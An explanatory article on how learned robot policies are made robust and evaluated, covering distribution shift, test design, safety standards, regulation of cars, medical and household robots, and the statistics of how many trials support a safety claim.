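# Robustness and evaluation of learned behaviour in safety-critical robots

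## What is learned behaviour in a robot, and what makes it robust?

Learned behaviour in a robot comes from a program fitted to data, whereas older robots followed rules written by an engineer. Driverless cars, robot arms and experimental surgical, care and household robots now depend on such programs to varying degrees. Much of the data is recorded from people, such as drivers or operators steering an arm through a task. Learned behaviour is robust if it stays acceptable when conditions change, and evaluation means finding out whether it does. Both robustness and evaluation matter most in safety-critical robots, whose mistakes can injure someone or do serious damage.

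### How a policy works

*CamAct* (2026), a paper on robot manipulation, describes a typical set-up for an arm that has to put a cup on a shelf: a Franka Research 3 arm, one external camera and another on the wrist, 50 demonstrations, and a limit of 300 steps per attempt. A demonstration is a recording of a person doing the task. The person often does it by teleoperation, which means controlling the arm directly from a distance, according to *LeRobot* (2026), a paper on an open-source library for robot learning. The recording can include camera images, the robot's state and the operator's commands, as *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) explains.

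The program that learns from these recordings is called a policy. It turns what the robot senses, and any instruction, into the next action. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) writes it as a probability distribution, π(A | o). The observation o consists of the camera images, the words of the instruction and the arm's joint readings. A is a chunk, a short sequence of future actions. At ten steps a second, a chunk of twenty actions covers two seconds of movement. The robot can carry out the first part of a chunk, take new images and compute a new chunk, repeating this until the cup is on the shelf or the 300 steps run out.

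The simplest way to train a policy is behaviour cloning, which adjusts the policy's weights (its internal numbers) so that it predicts the action the demonstrator took in each recorded situation. The usual probabilistic form minimises the sum of −log π(A | o) over all recorded pairs of observation o and action A. This sum has no term for a cup, a shelf or a breakage. It measures only how well the policy's mapping from images to movements agrees with the recordings, so a policy can score very well on it without representing the goal.

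Many recent policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are large policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. Most of a VLA's weights initially come from a model trained on images and text, and that training gives the VLA its knowledge of words like "cup". The review *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) reserves the term for systems that generate control commands directly, which excludes models that only select from a set of ready-made skills such as "grasp cup". The difference matters for testing because engineers can check each ready-made skill but can't list every movement a VLA might produce.

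An engineer could instead write the cup program by hand. Classical robotics divides the job into separate modules for estimating where the cup is, planning a path and following it. These modules contain rules such as "close the fingers until they measure five newtons" or "if the fingers close completely, open them and try again". A reviewer can check the rules one by one and find, for example, that none covers a cup lying on its side. But the engineer has to anticipate the situations the robot will face. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes specifying the desired action for every possible state as very manual and sometimes intractable.

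A policy spares the engineer that work but leaves the reviewer without rules to inspect. It may have millions or billions of weights, and no single weight handles cups lying on their sides. Failures are also harder to diagnose. *Physical AI*, a survey by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), lists several possible causes when the gripper closes without securing the cup: the position estimate was out of date, the grasp was unsuitable, or the arm moved late. In a modular program, an engineer can compare the estimated position with the real one, but a policy that goes straight from images to movements may contain no such estimate.

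The distinction between learned and hand-written behaviour is less clear in practice. A policy usually passes its targets to a conventional controller that drives the motors, and some robots use learned parts only for certain jobs. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) contrasts a household arm run end to end by one policy with a delivery drone that has separate modules for perception, prediction, planning and control. A readable rule can also be unsafe. For example, a hand-written program that always takes the shortest path to a shelf will drive the robot into a person's hand if the hand is in the way. In a column in Communications of the ACM, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson traces virtually all accidents involving software to unsafe requirements that the code implemented correctly.

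### Robust to what?

The statement "this arm is robust" is incomplete. In *Beyond generalization*, a philosophical analysis of robustness, Freiesleben and Grote (2023) argue that robustness relates a target, the thing that should stay stable, to a modifier, the thing that changes. It also needs a domain (how far the modifier may change) and a tolerance (how much the target may move in response). For the cup arm, the target could be the success rate, meaning the share of rollouts (complete attempts) that end with the cup upright on the shelf. The modifier could be the cup's starting position, the domain a square of table 40 centimetres across, and the tolerance five percentage points. This claim is specific enough that an afternoon of trials could cast serious doubt on it.

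A claim that a policy is robust can be refuted only if it states the range of changes it covers. Every policy withstands some change, if only a very small one, and none withstands every change, so without a stated range "robust" could describe every arm or none. The range also has to match what the testers varied. In the *CamAct* experiments, they randomised object positions in two of the four tasks, but not in the task of putting the cup on the shelf. A success rate from that task therefore supports no claim about cups that start somewhere else.

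A useful definition of robustness requires a policy's behaviour to stay acceptable across a stated range of conditions. Stability alone is too weak a requirement, since an arm that drops every cup in every kitchen is stable.

Real kitchens contain things that nobody thought to state. NIST, the US standards institute, extends the goal of robustness to uses that nobody initially anticipated in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework now under revision. But a tester cannot deliberately sample conditions that nobody has thought of, so a developer can only state where the tested range ends and prepare for what the arm does beyond it. NIST's wording tends to support this approach, because NIST asks that a system in an unexpected setting minimise potential harm to people, which is a different requirement from getting the cup onto the shelf.

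Where a robot needs approval, the stated range becomes its operating domain, which is the set of places, speeds, weather and tasks that the approval covers. The term in driving standards is "operational design domain". For the cup arm, the domain might be handling dry cups under 400 grams in one kitchen, with the lights on and no children in the room.

### When conditions change

Hornischer (2026) observes in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* that robustness in AI usually refers to some form of immunity to distribution shifts. A distribution shift is a difference between the situations a policy was trained on and those it now encounters. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a drone that flies at night with a vision model trained on daytime images. Only the mix of images changes in this case, and the correct interpretation of any given image stays the same. In other cases, the underlying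 relation between input and outcome changes, as when a drone's motors wear and the same command produces a different motion.

Shifts harm performance partly because a learned model can rely on details that happened to accompany the right answer in its data. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen pans only in kitchens may use the kitchen to recognise the pan, and then fail with a pan on a sofa. Similarly, if all 50 cup demonstrations took place on the same white table, the policy may locate the cup partly by the table's edge. This problem can occur even within the approved operating domain, which may include a steel cup that appears in none of the demonstrations.

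The timing of a change also matters. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark, separates static shifts, which testers set before an attempt and hold fixed, from runtime shifts, which happen while the robot is working. A new table or a different camera angle is a static shift, while runtime shifts include someone moving the cup as the gripper approaches, a hand blocking the camera, or a delay in the images. On a new table, the robot needs movements that suit an unfamiliar but steady scene. If someone moves the cup, the robot has to change its plan, and an arm halfway through a two-second chunk may keep heading for the old spot until the policy processes new images.

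Changes also differ in what they require of the arm. In *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) ask whether an expert would have to act differently. A red tablecloth or a reworded instruction doesn't change the correct movement. A higher shelf does, and a heavier cup can, even though the camera image doesn't show its weight. A robust policy has to ignore the tablecloth but respond to the shelf, so being insensitive to visual changes is not enough.

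### Success, robustness, reliability and safety

A high average success rate does not establish all four of these, though people often treat it as if it did. It does not establish even the first unless success is defined. The *Physical AI* survey by Gao and colleagues points out that a plain pass or fail can hide wrong placements, retries, human help and excessive force, and that a 90% success rate with retries is different from 90% at the first attempt.

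Even when success is well defined, robots with the same average success rate can behave very differently. If arm A places nine kinds of cup every time and the tenth kind never, while arm B places every kind nine times in ten, both average 90%. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) studies software agents, but it borrows from aviation, nuclear and automotive engineering, and its measure of consistency also applies to robots. The measure is the average of (2p − 1)² across tasks, where p is the success rate on each task. Arm A scores 1 and arm B scores 0.64. Arm B copes better with a change of cup, but arm A's failures are easier to manage. Its owner can keep the tenth kind of cup away from it, whereas nobody can predict which cup arm B will drop next.

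NIST takes its definition of reliability from an international standard: the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given interval and under given conditions. If an arm succeeds in 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, its chance of handling 100 cups without a failure is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. A factory arm that works with identical cups and a bolted-down shelf might be reliable but not robust, running for months without a fault and then failing when someone raises the shelf by five centimetres. Another arm might handle every cup and table in an afternoon's test, which shows robustness, but be unreliable because its finger pads wear smooth within the week. Usage varies, and Rabanser and colleagues treat robustness and safety as parts of reliability. NIST defines each separately, which makes it easier to see when a robot has one of these properties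 but lacks another.

Safety is the absence of harm, and it can vary independently of the other properties. A light, slow arm that handles plastic cups above a rubber mat may fail in half its attempts and never hurt anyone. Another arm may shelve every cup for a year, on every table in its stated range, while swinging at speed past the place where a seated person's head would be. Every placement counts as a success, but the arm could hit someone who leans forward. Leveson's column gives the example of a gun fired first in an empty desert and then in a crowded mall. The gun is just as reliable and the action is the same, but firing it in the mall is unsafe. Nobody can therefore certify a policy as safe on its own. The judgement has to cover the arm, the cup, the room and the people in it, and swapping plastic cups for glass ones can change the answer even if the success rate stays the same.

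### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

Testers can evaluate the cup policy in two basic ways. In an open-loop test, they feed it recorded images and compare its predicted actions with the demonstrator's. This test is inexpensive and repeatable, and it breaks no cups, but the policy's predictions have no effect on the next image, which always comes from the recording. In a closed-loop test, the policy moves a real or simulated arm, and the next image shows the result. If the gripper stops a centimetre short, the policy must continue from there, perhaps in a position that no demonstrator visited and where further errors are more likely.

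A policy with low open-loop error can therefore still fail to get the cup to the shelf. High error can also mislead, because a policy that grips the rim when the demonstrator used the handle differs from the recording but may do the job just as well. Open-loop tests are useful for finding faults and discarding weak candidates, but only a closed-loop test can show whether a policy recovers from a mistake or responds when someone moves the cup. A closed-loop test in simulation can show this only to the extent that the simulator models the physics correctly.

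### Why the kind of robot matters

How much harm a failure can do depends on the machine. A two-tonne car at 50 kilometres an hour carries about 190 kilojoules of kinetic energy, while five kilograms of robot arm moving at half a metre a second carry less than one joule. The car also needs around two seconds and 14 metres to brake hard on a dry road, so a correct decision to stop can still come too late. A surgical robot moves slowly in a fairly controlled setting, but its instruments are already inside the patient, so distance provides no safety margin. Household robots usually carry little energy but meet the widest variety of objects, rooms and people, including small children. An arm behind a factory fence is the easiest case in nearly every respect. These machines differ most in their fallback, meaning what the robot does when it cannot continue normally. The fenced arm can usually just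 stop, but a car that stops in a motorway lane creates a new danger, a surgical robot that freezes may leave a vessel bleeding, and a care robot cannot simply let go of the person it is helping out of bed.

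## What must a robot be shown to do before it may work near people?

No single test clears a robot to work near people, and who decides varies. A US carmaker certifies its own vehicles, a maker of surgical robots needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and a company selling a household robot in Europe often signs its own declaration that the machine meets the law. Much of the technical detail is in standards written by committees of engineers, which are binding only when a law, a regulator or a customer requires them.

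### Faults, shortcomings and the safety case

Suppose a driverless car uses a learned component to detect pedestrians in camera images. The car may hit someone because something in it broke, a danger carmakers address with ISO 26262, the standard for functional safety. Engineers list the hazards that a malfunction could cause and rate each one by how badly it could hurt people, how often the car is in the relevant situation, and how easily a driver could keep control. These ratings determine an integrity level from A to D. Level D has the strictest design rules and a target of less than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours. A driverless car has nobody at the wheel to keep control, so its hazards tend to be rated at the higher levels. Under the standard, the computer running the pedestrian detector must detect a corrupted weight or a late image, and the car must respond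 safely if the detector stops working.

A detector can run exactly as built and still miss a person in a wheelchair at dusk. ISO 21448 covers such harm, where a system has no fault but is not good enough for the situation. Engineers look for triggering conditions, such as low sun or an umbrella that hides half a body. They sort scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, fix or exclude the known hazards, and search for unknown ones in simulation and on the road. The search is long for learned components because they have no readable rules that show where they stop working. Under ISO 21448, the developer decides how much remaining risk is acceptable and must justify the choice.

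UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The top claim might be that a car can safely carry passengers at up to 60 km/h in one district. That claim depends on the car giving way to pedestrians, which depends on it detecting them at night. The evidence for detection might be a test with 2,000 night-time encounters. An independent assessor then looks for gaps in this argument, such as whether any of the encounters happened in rain, whether the developer retrained the detector after the test, and whether 2,000 encounters are enough to support the claimed detection rate. UL 4600 also requires the company to choose indicators that would reveal a wrong claim once the cars are in service. The standard has long lists of things to consider but doesn't set a crash rate that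 a car must achieve.

The quality of a safety case depends on the people who try to find faults in it. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the safety case had missed the most important dangers, partly because those involved in preparing it assumed from the start that an aircraft with decades of service was safe. A developer whose vehicles have driven millions of kilometres without incident could easily make the same assumption.

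### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for machine learning

ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 give engineers little help in judging a training set. ISO/PAS 8800 addresses that gap for series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) lists it as a first edition from December 2024. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is quicker to produce and more provisional than a full standard. *Introducing ISO/PAS 8800* (2025), a notice from the testing company SGS, presents the specification as a complement to ISO 26262, to be used together with ISO 21448.

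According to BSI, the British standards body, the document covers safety requirements for the learned function, the quality and completeness of data, design measures that limit the effects of failures, testing, and evidence for the overall safety argument. For the pedestrian detector, the team might turn "don't hit pedestrians" into something measurable, such as a maximum share of pedestrians missed within 40 metres. It might then check that the data include wheelchairs, umbrellas and unlit streets, add a radar check that doesn't depend on the same learned model, and keep the results as evidence for the safety case. The team has to choose and defend the numbers itself.

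According to ISO, the document covers the principles of well-understood kinds of machine learning, but not the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks. That leaves a lot to the developer of a car in which one large policy turns camera images into steering commands. Such a car may have no separate pedestrian detector to set requirements for.

### Cars

US federal law has no approval step for a new car. The manufacturer certifies that the vehicle meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover equipment such as brakes, mirrors and airbags, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can check afterwards. None of these standards includes a driving test for an automated system. States set their own conditions for driverless operation, but a learned driving policy can reach public roads without a federal official examining its test results.

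Tesla's Cybercab is a two-seat taxi without a permanent steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla began commercial service with a small number of them in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026, having told NHTSA that they complied with all applicable standards. The agency opened an audit the same day. NOTUS's *Feds Open Probe Into Elon Musk's Autonomous Taxis* (2026) reports that Tesla had already sent dozens of the taxis into the streets. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) puts the number of vehicles at about 1,000 and focuses on what process and technical data Tesla relied on, and how far its certification depended on deciding that certain standards do not apply to such a car. A rule about a brake pedal, for example, is hard to apply to a car without one. Even if the audit fully supports Tesla's certification, it will provide little evidence of how well the learned policy drives.

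Federal regulators scrutinise driving behaviour mainly through recalls. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA within five working days and fix it free of charge, possibly with a software update. The law defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and sets no crash rate below which a defect is exempt, so Waymo has had to recall its software even though its fleet's overall crash rate is low.

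Britain chose to approve self-driving vehicles in advance. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government authorises vehicles that can drive themselves safely and legally, and a company takes responsibility for how each one drives. The Act requires the government to write safety principles that aim for these vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. Ministers plan to start the full scheme in the second half of 2027.

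The United Nations text is close to the British one. On 24 June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle rules adopted a regulation that Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes as the first international one for fully driverless systems. It is not yet in force. According to a notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July, Regulation 185 counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months, so the earliest it could enter into force is the end of January 2027. A parallel global regulation for countries that don't take part in the UN approval system, such as the United States, has effect only where a country writes it into its own law.

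The UN rules require manufacturers to have an audited safety management system for the vehicle's whole life. Their test environments, including virtual ones, must also meet strict criteria for credibility (UN News, 2026). According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, the Japanese co-chair explained that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on fixed tests with pass marks. This approach suits learned behaviour, since a developer could train a policy to pass any published list of manoeuvres. It also demands a lot of the official who reads the safety case. Guidance for that official is still being written. An outline that NHTSA submitted in October 2026 proposes chapters on remote assistance, work zones, safety cases and maintenance (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

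The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets approval rules for fully automated vehicles. As adopted, it includes an indicative criterion of one death per ten million hours of operation, or one per 400 million kilometres at an average of 40 km/h. The manufacturer may use a different measure if it can show that the result leaves no unreasonable risk.

### Medical robots

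The FDA sorts devices by risk. A moderate-risk device usually reaches the market through the 510(k) route, in which its maker shows that it is substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. A new kind of moderate-risk device goes through the De Novo process. High-risk devices generally need premarket approval, which requires the maker to show safety and effectiveness directly.

Agler (2026), in *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices*, slides by an official in the FDA's device centre, warns that adding autonomy to a moderate-risk device can change its regulatory route, so that it may need premarket approval. Agler lists dangers that are greater than with ordinary surgical robots: the machine may complete an error before anyone can interrupt it, the surgeon may defer to a wrong recommendation, and a surgeon with less to do may lose track of the patient's condition. Agler suggests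 evidence that includes bench tests, animal and clinical studies, validation of the algorithm, and trials of how people use the device. Modest forms of learned behaviour have already passed regulatory review. Agler's examples include Moon Surgical's Maestro, which uses machine learning to follow an instrument and move the camera to keep it in view.

The FDA has not yet settled what it will require of surgical robots that do more than hold the camera. In September 2026 it published a 50-page draft guidance on surgical robots that covers delay, control of instrument position, software, clinical data and training (Kelly, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*, 2026). The draft applies to robots under a practitioner's direct control or supervision. It excludes autonomous robots and those that a surgeon operates from outside the operating room, although some of its recommendations may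 be relevant to them (Medmarc, *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems*, 2026).

The FDA took up the excluded robots at a public workshop on 2 and 3 December 2026. In its announcement, *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026), the agency invited manufacturers, clinicians and patients to share experience to help it weigh benefits against risks. The agenda included terminology, which suggests the work is at an early stage. RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise* reports that the FDA has authorised more than 50 robotic systems, so the agency has long experience with robots but much less with robots that decide what to do next. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that AI and surgical robots are among its guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal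 year.

No general accuracy figure applies to these machines, and it is hard to see how one could. In a white paper, the American surgeons' society SAGES gives the example of systems that lay a virtual image over a patient's anatomy, where a misalignment of only 0.2 millimetres near the coronary vessels could damage critical structures. An error of that size would be harmless in many other operations. The society also complains that regulators have no standard measures for judging such alignment.

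Retraining can make a learned device better or worse. Normally, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness needs a new submission to the FDA. Since 2022, US law has also allowed a "predetermined change control plan", which the FDA reviews along with the device. In the plan, the maker describes the intended changes, the data and tests it will use for each, and the risks they could bring. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission. A plan for a camera robot might allow retraining on images of new instruments if the tracking error stays below a stated limit, but it could not allow changing the robot into one that cuts tissue.

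Large general-purpose models are hard to fit into this scheme because the company that sells the robot may not have trained the model inside it. In a discussion paper summarised in Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA raises the possibility that model developers could file confidential information with the agency for device makers to refer to. It also asks whether systems that take several steps with less human review need extra evaluation.

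### Robot arms, household robots and care robots

Industrial arms come closest to having a pass mark. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers the robot in one part and the complete installation in another. The installer can keep people away with a fence, stop the arm before anyone reaches it, or limit how hard it can hit. For the last option, the standard gives limits on force and pressure for different parts of the body, which ISO first published separately in 2016. These include force limits for body parts trapped against a surface, such as 140 newtons for a hand and 65 for the face. The hand's limit doubles for a brief impact in which it can move away, but the standard allows no such impact to the face.

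The limits can be converted into maximum speeds. In the simple model behind the tables, the peak force of an impact is F = v√(μk), where v is the speed, k is the stiffness of the body part, and μ is an effective mass that combines robot and body (1/μ = 1/m_robot + 1/m_body). For the chest, the tables give a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre, a mass of 40 kilograms and a brief-impact limit of 280 newtons. An arm with an effective mass of 10 kilograms may therefore move at no more than about 0.63 metres a second. If its effective mass is 20 kilograms, the maximum speed falls to about 0.48 metres a second.

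These limits are attractive for learned behaviour because a conventional safety controller can cap the arm's speed and force regardless of what movement the policy requests. But the installer has to know what the arm will be holding. A gentle push with a cup may be within the pressure limit when the same push with a kitchen knife is far outside it. If the policy can pick up whatever it is told to, it is very hard to list every object the arm might hold.

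The standard for home and care robots is ISO 13482, published in 2014. It covers mobile servant robots, robots that physically assist a person, and robots that carry people, but excludes medical devices. A robot that helps a resident out of bed may therefore fall under ISO 13482 or under medical law, depending on what its maker says it is for. Under the standard, the manufacturer assesses the hazards, removes those it can through design, adds protective functions, and warns users about the remaining hazards. The standard lists wrong autonomous decisions as a hazard but sets no minimum success rate. ISO has been working on a revision that would extend the standard to service robots more generally.

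A two-legged robot that loses power falls over, possibly onto someone, so the older standards' assumption that cutting the power makes a machine safe doesn't hold for humanoids and other balancing robots. To address this, ISO began drafting ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial robots that must actively keep their balance. Until ISO publishes it, each manufacturer has to make its own safety case for how its robot stops, sits down or falls.

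### Which European date covers robots?

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including risk management, data quality and human oversight. In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. Recital 40 of the text from the Council of the EU (2026) gives two new dates: 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed fields, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Most robots belong to the second group, so the later date usually applies to them, though news reports often quote the earlier one.

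Medical robots will come under the AI Act directly from 2 August 2028. Robot arms and most household robots are legally machinery, and an amendment exempted machinery from the Act's direct duties. According to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, the new Machinery Regulation will apply instead from 20 January 2027, and the Commission must add matching AI requirements to it by 2 August 2028. So a robot arm sold in Europe in 2027 will have to meet general machinery rules, but not yet the detailed AI requirements.

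Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* criticises the change, arguing that workers can die when AI that is supposed to protect them fails, so strict requirements for it are not just an administrative burden. Lawmakers respond that the machinery rules must provide a consistent level of protection. EUROGIP thinks the result will depend on what the Commission writes, which seems right.

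The Machinery Regulation also requires an outside assessment for six categories of product. According to the European Parliament's list, two of them cover "self-evolving" machine learning that performs a safety function. A learned system that stops an arm when it sees a person could fall into one of these categories, but a learned policy that only moves cups, with a separate conventional system limiting force, probably would not. Much of the learned behaviour in European homes may therefore reach the market after being assessed only by its manufacturer.

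### The requirements side by side

| Robot and rule | Who decides | Evidence | Numerical threshold | After a software change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, United States | Manufacturer certifies; NHTSA checks later | Compliance with vehicle equipment standards | None for driving behaviour | No general prior approval; an update that fixes a safety defect is a recall |
| Cars, Britain (full scheme planned for late 2027) | Government authorises | Proof that the car drives safely and legally | None; careful and competent driver | Company must keep meeting the test; government can suspend authorisation |
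| Cars, UN Regulation 185 (not yet in force) | National approval authority | Safety case, audited management system, credible tests | No single crash rate | Manufacturer manages updates and reports changes that affect approval |
| Cars, EU rules of 2022 | National approval authority | Safety assessment, tests and monitoring | Indicative: one death per 10 million hours | Changes that affect approval go back to the authority |
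| Medical robots, United States | FDA | Equivalence to an existing device, or proof of safety and effectiveness | None in general | New submission for significant changes, unless an authorised plan covers them |
| Medical robots, EU | Usually an independent assessment body | Clinical and technical evidence; AI Act duties from 2 August 2028 | None in general | Significant changes need a new assessment |
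| Household and care robots, ISO 13482 | Usually the manufacturer | Hazard assessment and tests of protective functions | No minimum success rate | Manufacturer reassesses the hazards |
| Robot arms, ISO 10218 | Manufacturer and installer | Risk assessment and measured contact | Force and pressure limits by body part | Installer reassesses and retests what the change affects |
| Balancing robots, ISO 25785-1 (draft) | Manufacturer, for now | Its own argument about falling and stopping | None yet | Manufacturer reassesses |
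| Machinery, EU | Manufacturer; outside body for listed products | Conformity with the Machinery Regulation from 20 January 2027 | None for learned behaviour | Whoever makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's duties |

Europe's transitional rule could discourage improvement. Under recital 39 of the Council's text, a maker may keep selling a high-risk system after the deadline without meeting the new duties if it sold at least one unit of the same model beforehand and does not significantly change the design. The maker of a surgical robot might then hesitate to replace an old model with a better one, because the replacement would have to meet all the new duties.

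### How safe is safe enough?

Where the law sets no numerical threshold, someone has to choose what to compare the robot with. For driverless cars, the most permissive standard is the average human driver. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a research institute, argued for this standard in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They modelled the effect of selling driverless cars once they were 10% safer than average drivers, instead of waiting until they were nearly perfect. In most of their scenarios, selling them earlier saved more lives, sometimes hundreds of thousands over several decades. The argument is strong if the cars do improve with use. But the average includes drunk, exhausted and reckless drivers, so a passenger who would otherwise have taken a taxi with a sober professional driver gains nothing from a car that is only slightly safer than average.

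The British and UN rules therefore compare the car with a careful driver. This is fairer but harder to measure, because crash statistics do not show which drivers were being careful. One way to measure it is to model such a driver. An earlier UN rule on automated lane keeping, Regulation 157, assumes a driver who takes 0.4 seconds to judge a risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and who then brakes at up to 0.774 g. A computer can easily react faster than that, but a test of reactions does not check whether the car would slow down beside a row of parked cars before a child ran out, as a careful person would. A proposed amendment to the UN guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would allow both reference drivers and tests of behaviour, without treating either as better, and would have manufacturers explain how they apply the concept of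 a careful driver.

A stricter view is that a car must pose no unreasonable risk in any situation its maker could foresee, however safe it is on average. Philip Koopman, who led the drafting of UL 4600, and the law professor William Widen defend a version of this view in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). They argue that fewer crashes overall do not excuse negligent driving in a particular case, or shifting risk onto vulnerable people. This test is difficult to apply because someone has to interpret "unreasonable" each time. The UN regulation combines it with the comparison to a careful driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

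An invented example shows how the tests can give different results. Over 100 million kilometres, average drivers would have 100 injury crashes, careful drivers 60 and the fleet 40. But ten of the fleet's crashes happen at night-time roadworks, where it has driven only one million kilometres and careful drivers would have had one crash. The fleet easily beats the average driver. Whether it beats the careful driver depends on whether the manufacturer compares total crashes or only those at roadworks, where the fleet has ten times as many. It fails the test of unreasonable risk, because roadworks are foreseeable and the people being hit are mostly workers on foot who never chose to ride in the car. The manufacturer could remove this failure in an afternoon by excluding night-time roadworks from the fleet's operating domain, but the policy would be no better at driving through them.

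## How many tests does it take to support a safety claim?

The number of tests needed depends mainly on how low a failure rate the claim states. A robot that passes every test may still fail sometimes, because a short series of tests can easily miss a rare failure. Statistical methods can use the test results to put an upper limit on the plausible failure rate. The same reasoning applies to an arm that shelves cups for an afternoon and to a fleet of cars that drives for years.

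### Tests without a failure

Suppose an arm has an unknown probability p of failing each time it puts a cup on a shelf. If the attempts are independent, its chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. A tester who has just seen n successes can ask how large p would have to be to make such a run unlikely. If "unlikely" means a 5% chance, the answer comes from solving

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After 100 attempts without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the arm fails less than about 3% of the time (the exact figure is 2.95%). This means that an arm with a higher failure rate would pass the test less than 5% of the time, not that this particular arm has a 95% probability of having a failure rate below 3%.

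The rule also gives the number of tests a claim needs. Supporting a claim of a failure rate below 1% takes 299 successes in a row, and a claim of a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000. A pedestrian detector that missed nobody in 2,000 night-time encounters would support a claimed miss rate of no more than 0.15%, or one pedestrian in about 670. At that rate, a car that passes a few hundred pedestrians a night would still overlook one every few nights on average.

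Most tests include some failures, and the Clopper-Pearson interval, also called the exact interval, can handle any number of them. Its lower end is the success rate that would produce a result at least as good as the observed one 2.5% of the time. Its upper end is the rate that would produce a result at least as bad 2.5% of the time. For 18 successes in 20 trials, the interval runs from 68.3% to 98.8%. For 90 in 100, the same success rate, it runs from 82.4% to 95.1%. A score of 20 out of 20 has a lower bound of 0.025^(1/20), or 83.2%, which Gao and colleagues also give in their *Physical AI* survey. The 3/n rule gives a slightly higher bound, 85%, mainly because it puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side. Under either bound, 20 successes in 20 trials are compatible with an arm that drops one cup in seven.

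### Comparing two policies

Developers often want to know whether a new policy is better than the old one. That takes more trials, because both success rates are uncertain. The developer has to choose a significance level, which is the chance of declaring a difference between two equally good policies, and a power, which is the chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. At 5% significance and 80% power, the usual approximation for the number of trials per policy is

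n ≈ [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and p̄ is their average. For rates of 60% and 70%, the top of the fraction is about 3.56 and the bottom is 0.01, so each policy needs 356 trials, as Gao and colleagues report. At three minutes per rollout, including the time to reset the table, the comparison takes about 36 hours. The cost rises steeply as the gap narrows. Telling 60% from 90% takes only 32 trials per policy, but telling 60% from 65% takes 1,471.

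Robotics laboratories usually run far fewer tests. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, put the feasible number at roughly 10 to 60 per setting. The survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes a worked example with 20 trials per policy, in which an 18-point lead still left more than a one-in-ten chance that the leading policy was the worse one. The survey also calculates that estimating a single success rate to within ten points takes about 100 real rollouts. For safety, the main worry is that a retrained arm that has become somewhat worse will often show "no significant difference" in a small comparison, and its developer may read that as proof that nothing has changed.

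### Stopping a test early

An ordinary fixed-size test is valid only if the number of trials is set in advance. If a tester runs 20 trials and then 20 more because the result is unclear, the extra look gives two equally good policies another chance to seem different by luck. Five evenly spaced looks, each at the 5% level, raise the risk of a false positive to about 14%. Sequential tests divide a single 5% risk among all the looks, so the tester can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

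Snyder and colleagues designed such a test, called STEP, for results that are either success or failure. The tester first sets the acceptable risk of a false positive and a maximum number of trials. Before the trials begin, a computer calculates which of the possible pairs of scores after each trial would justify stopping. It selects as many pairs as it can while keeping the accumulated risk of a false positive within a limit that rises by the same amount with each trial. For example, a score of 9 to 2 might end the test, while 6 to 4 would not.

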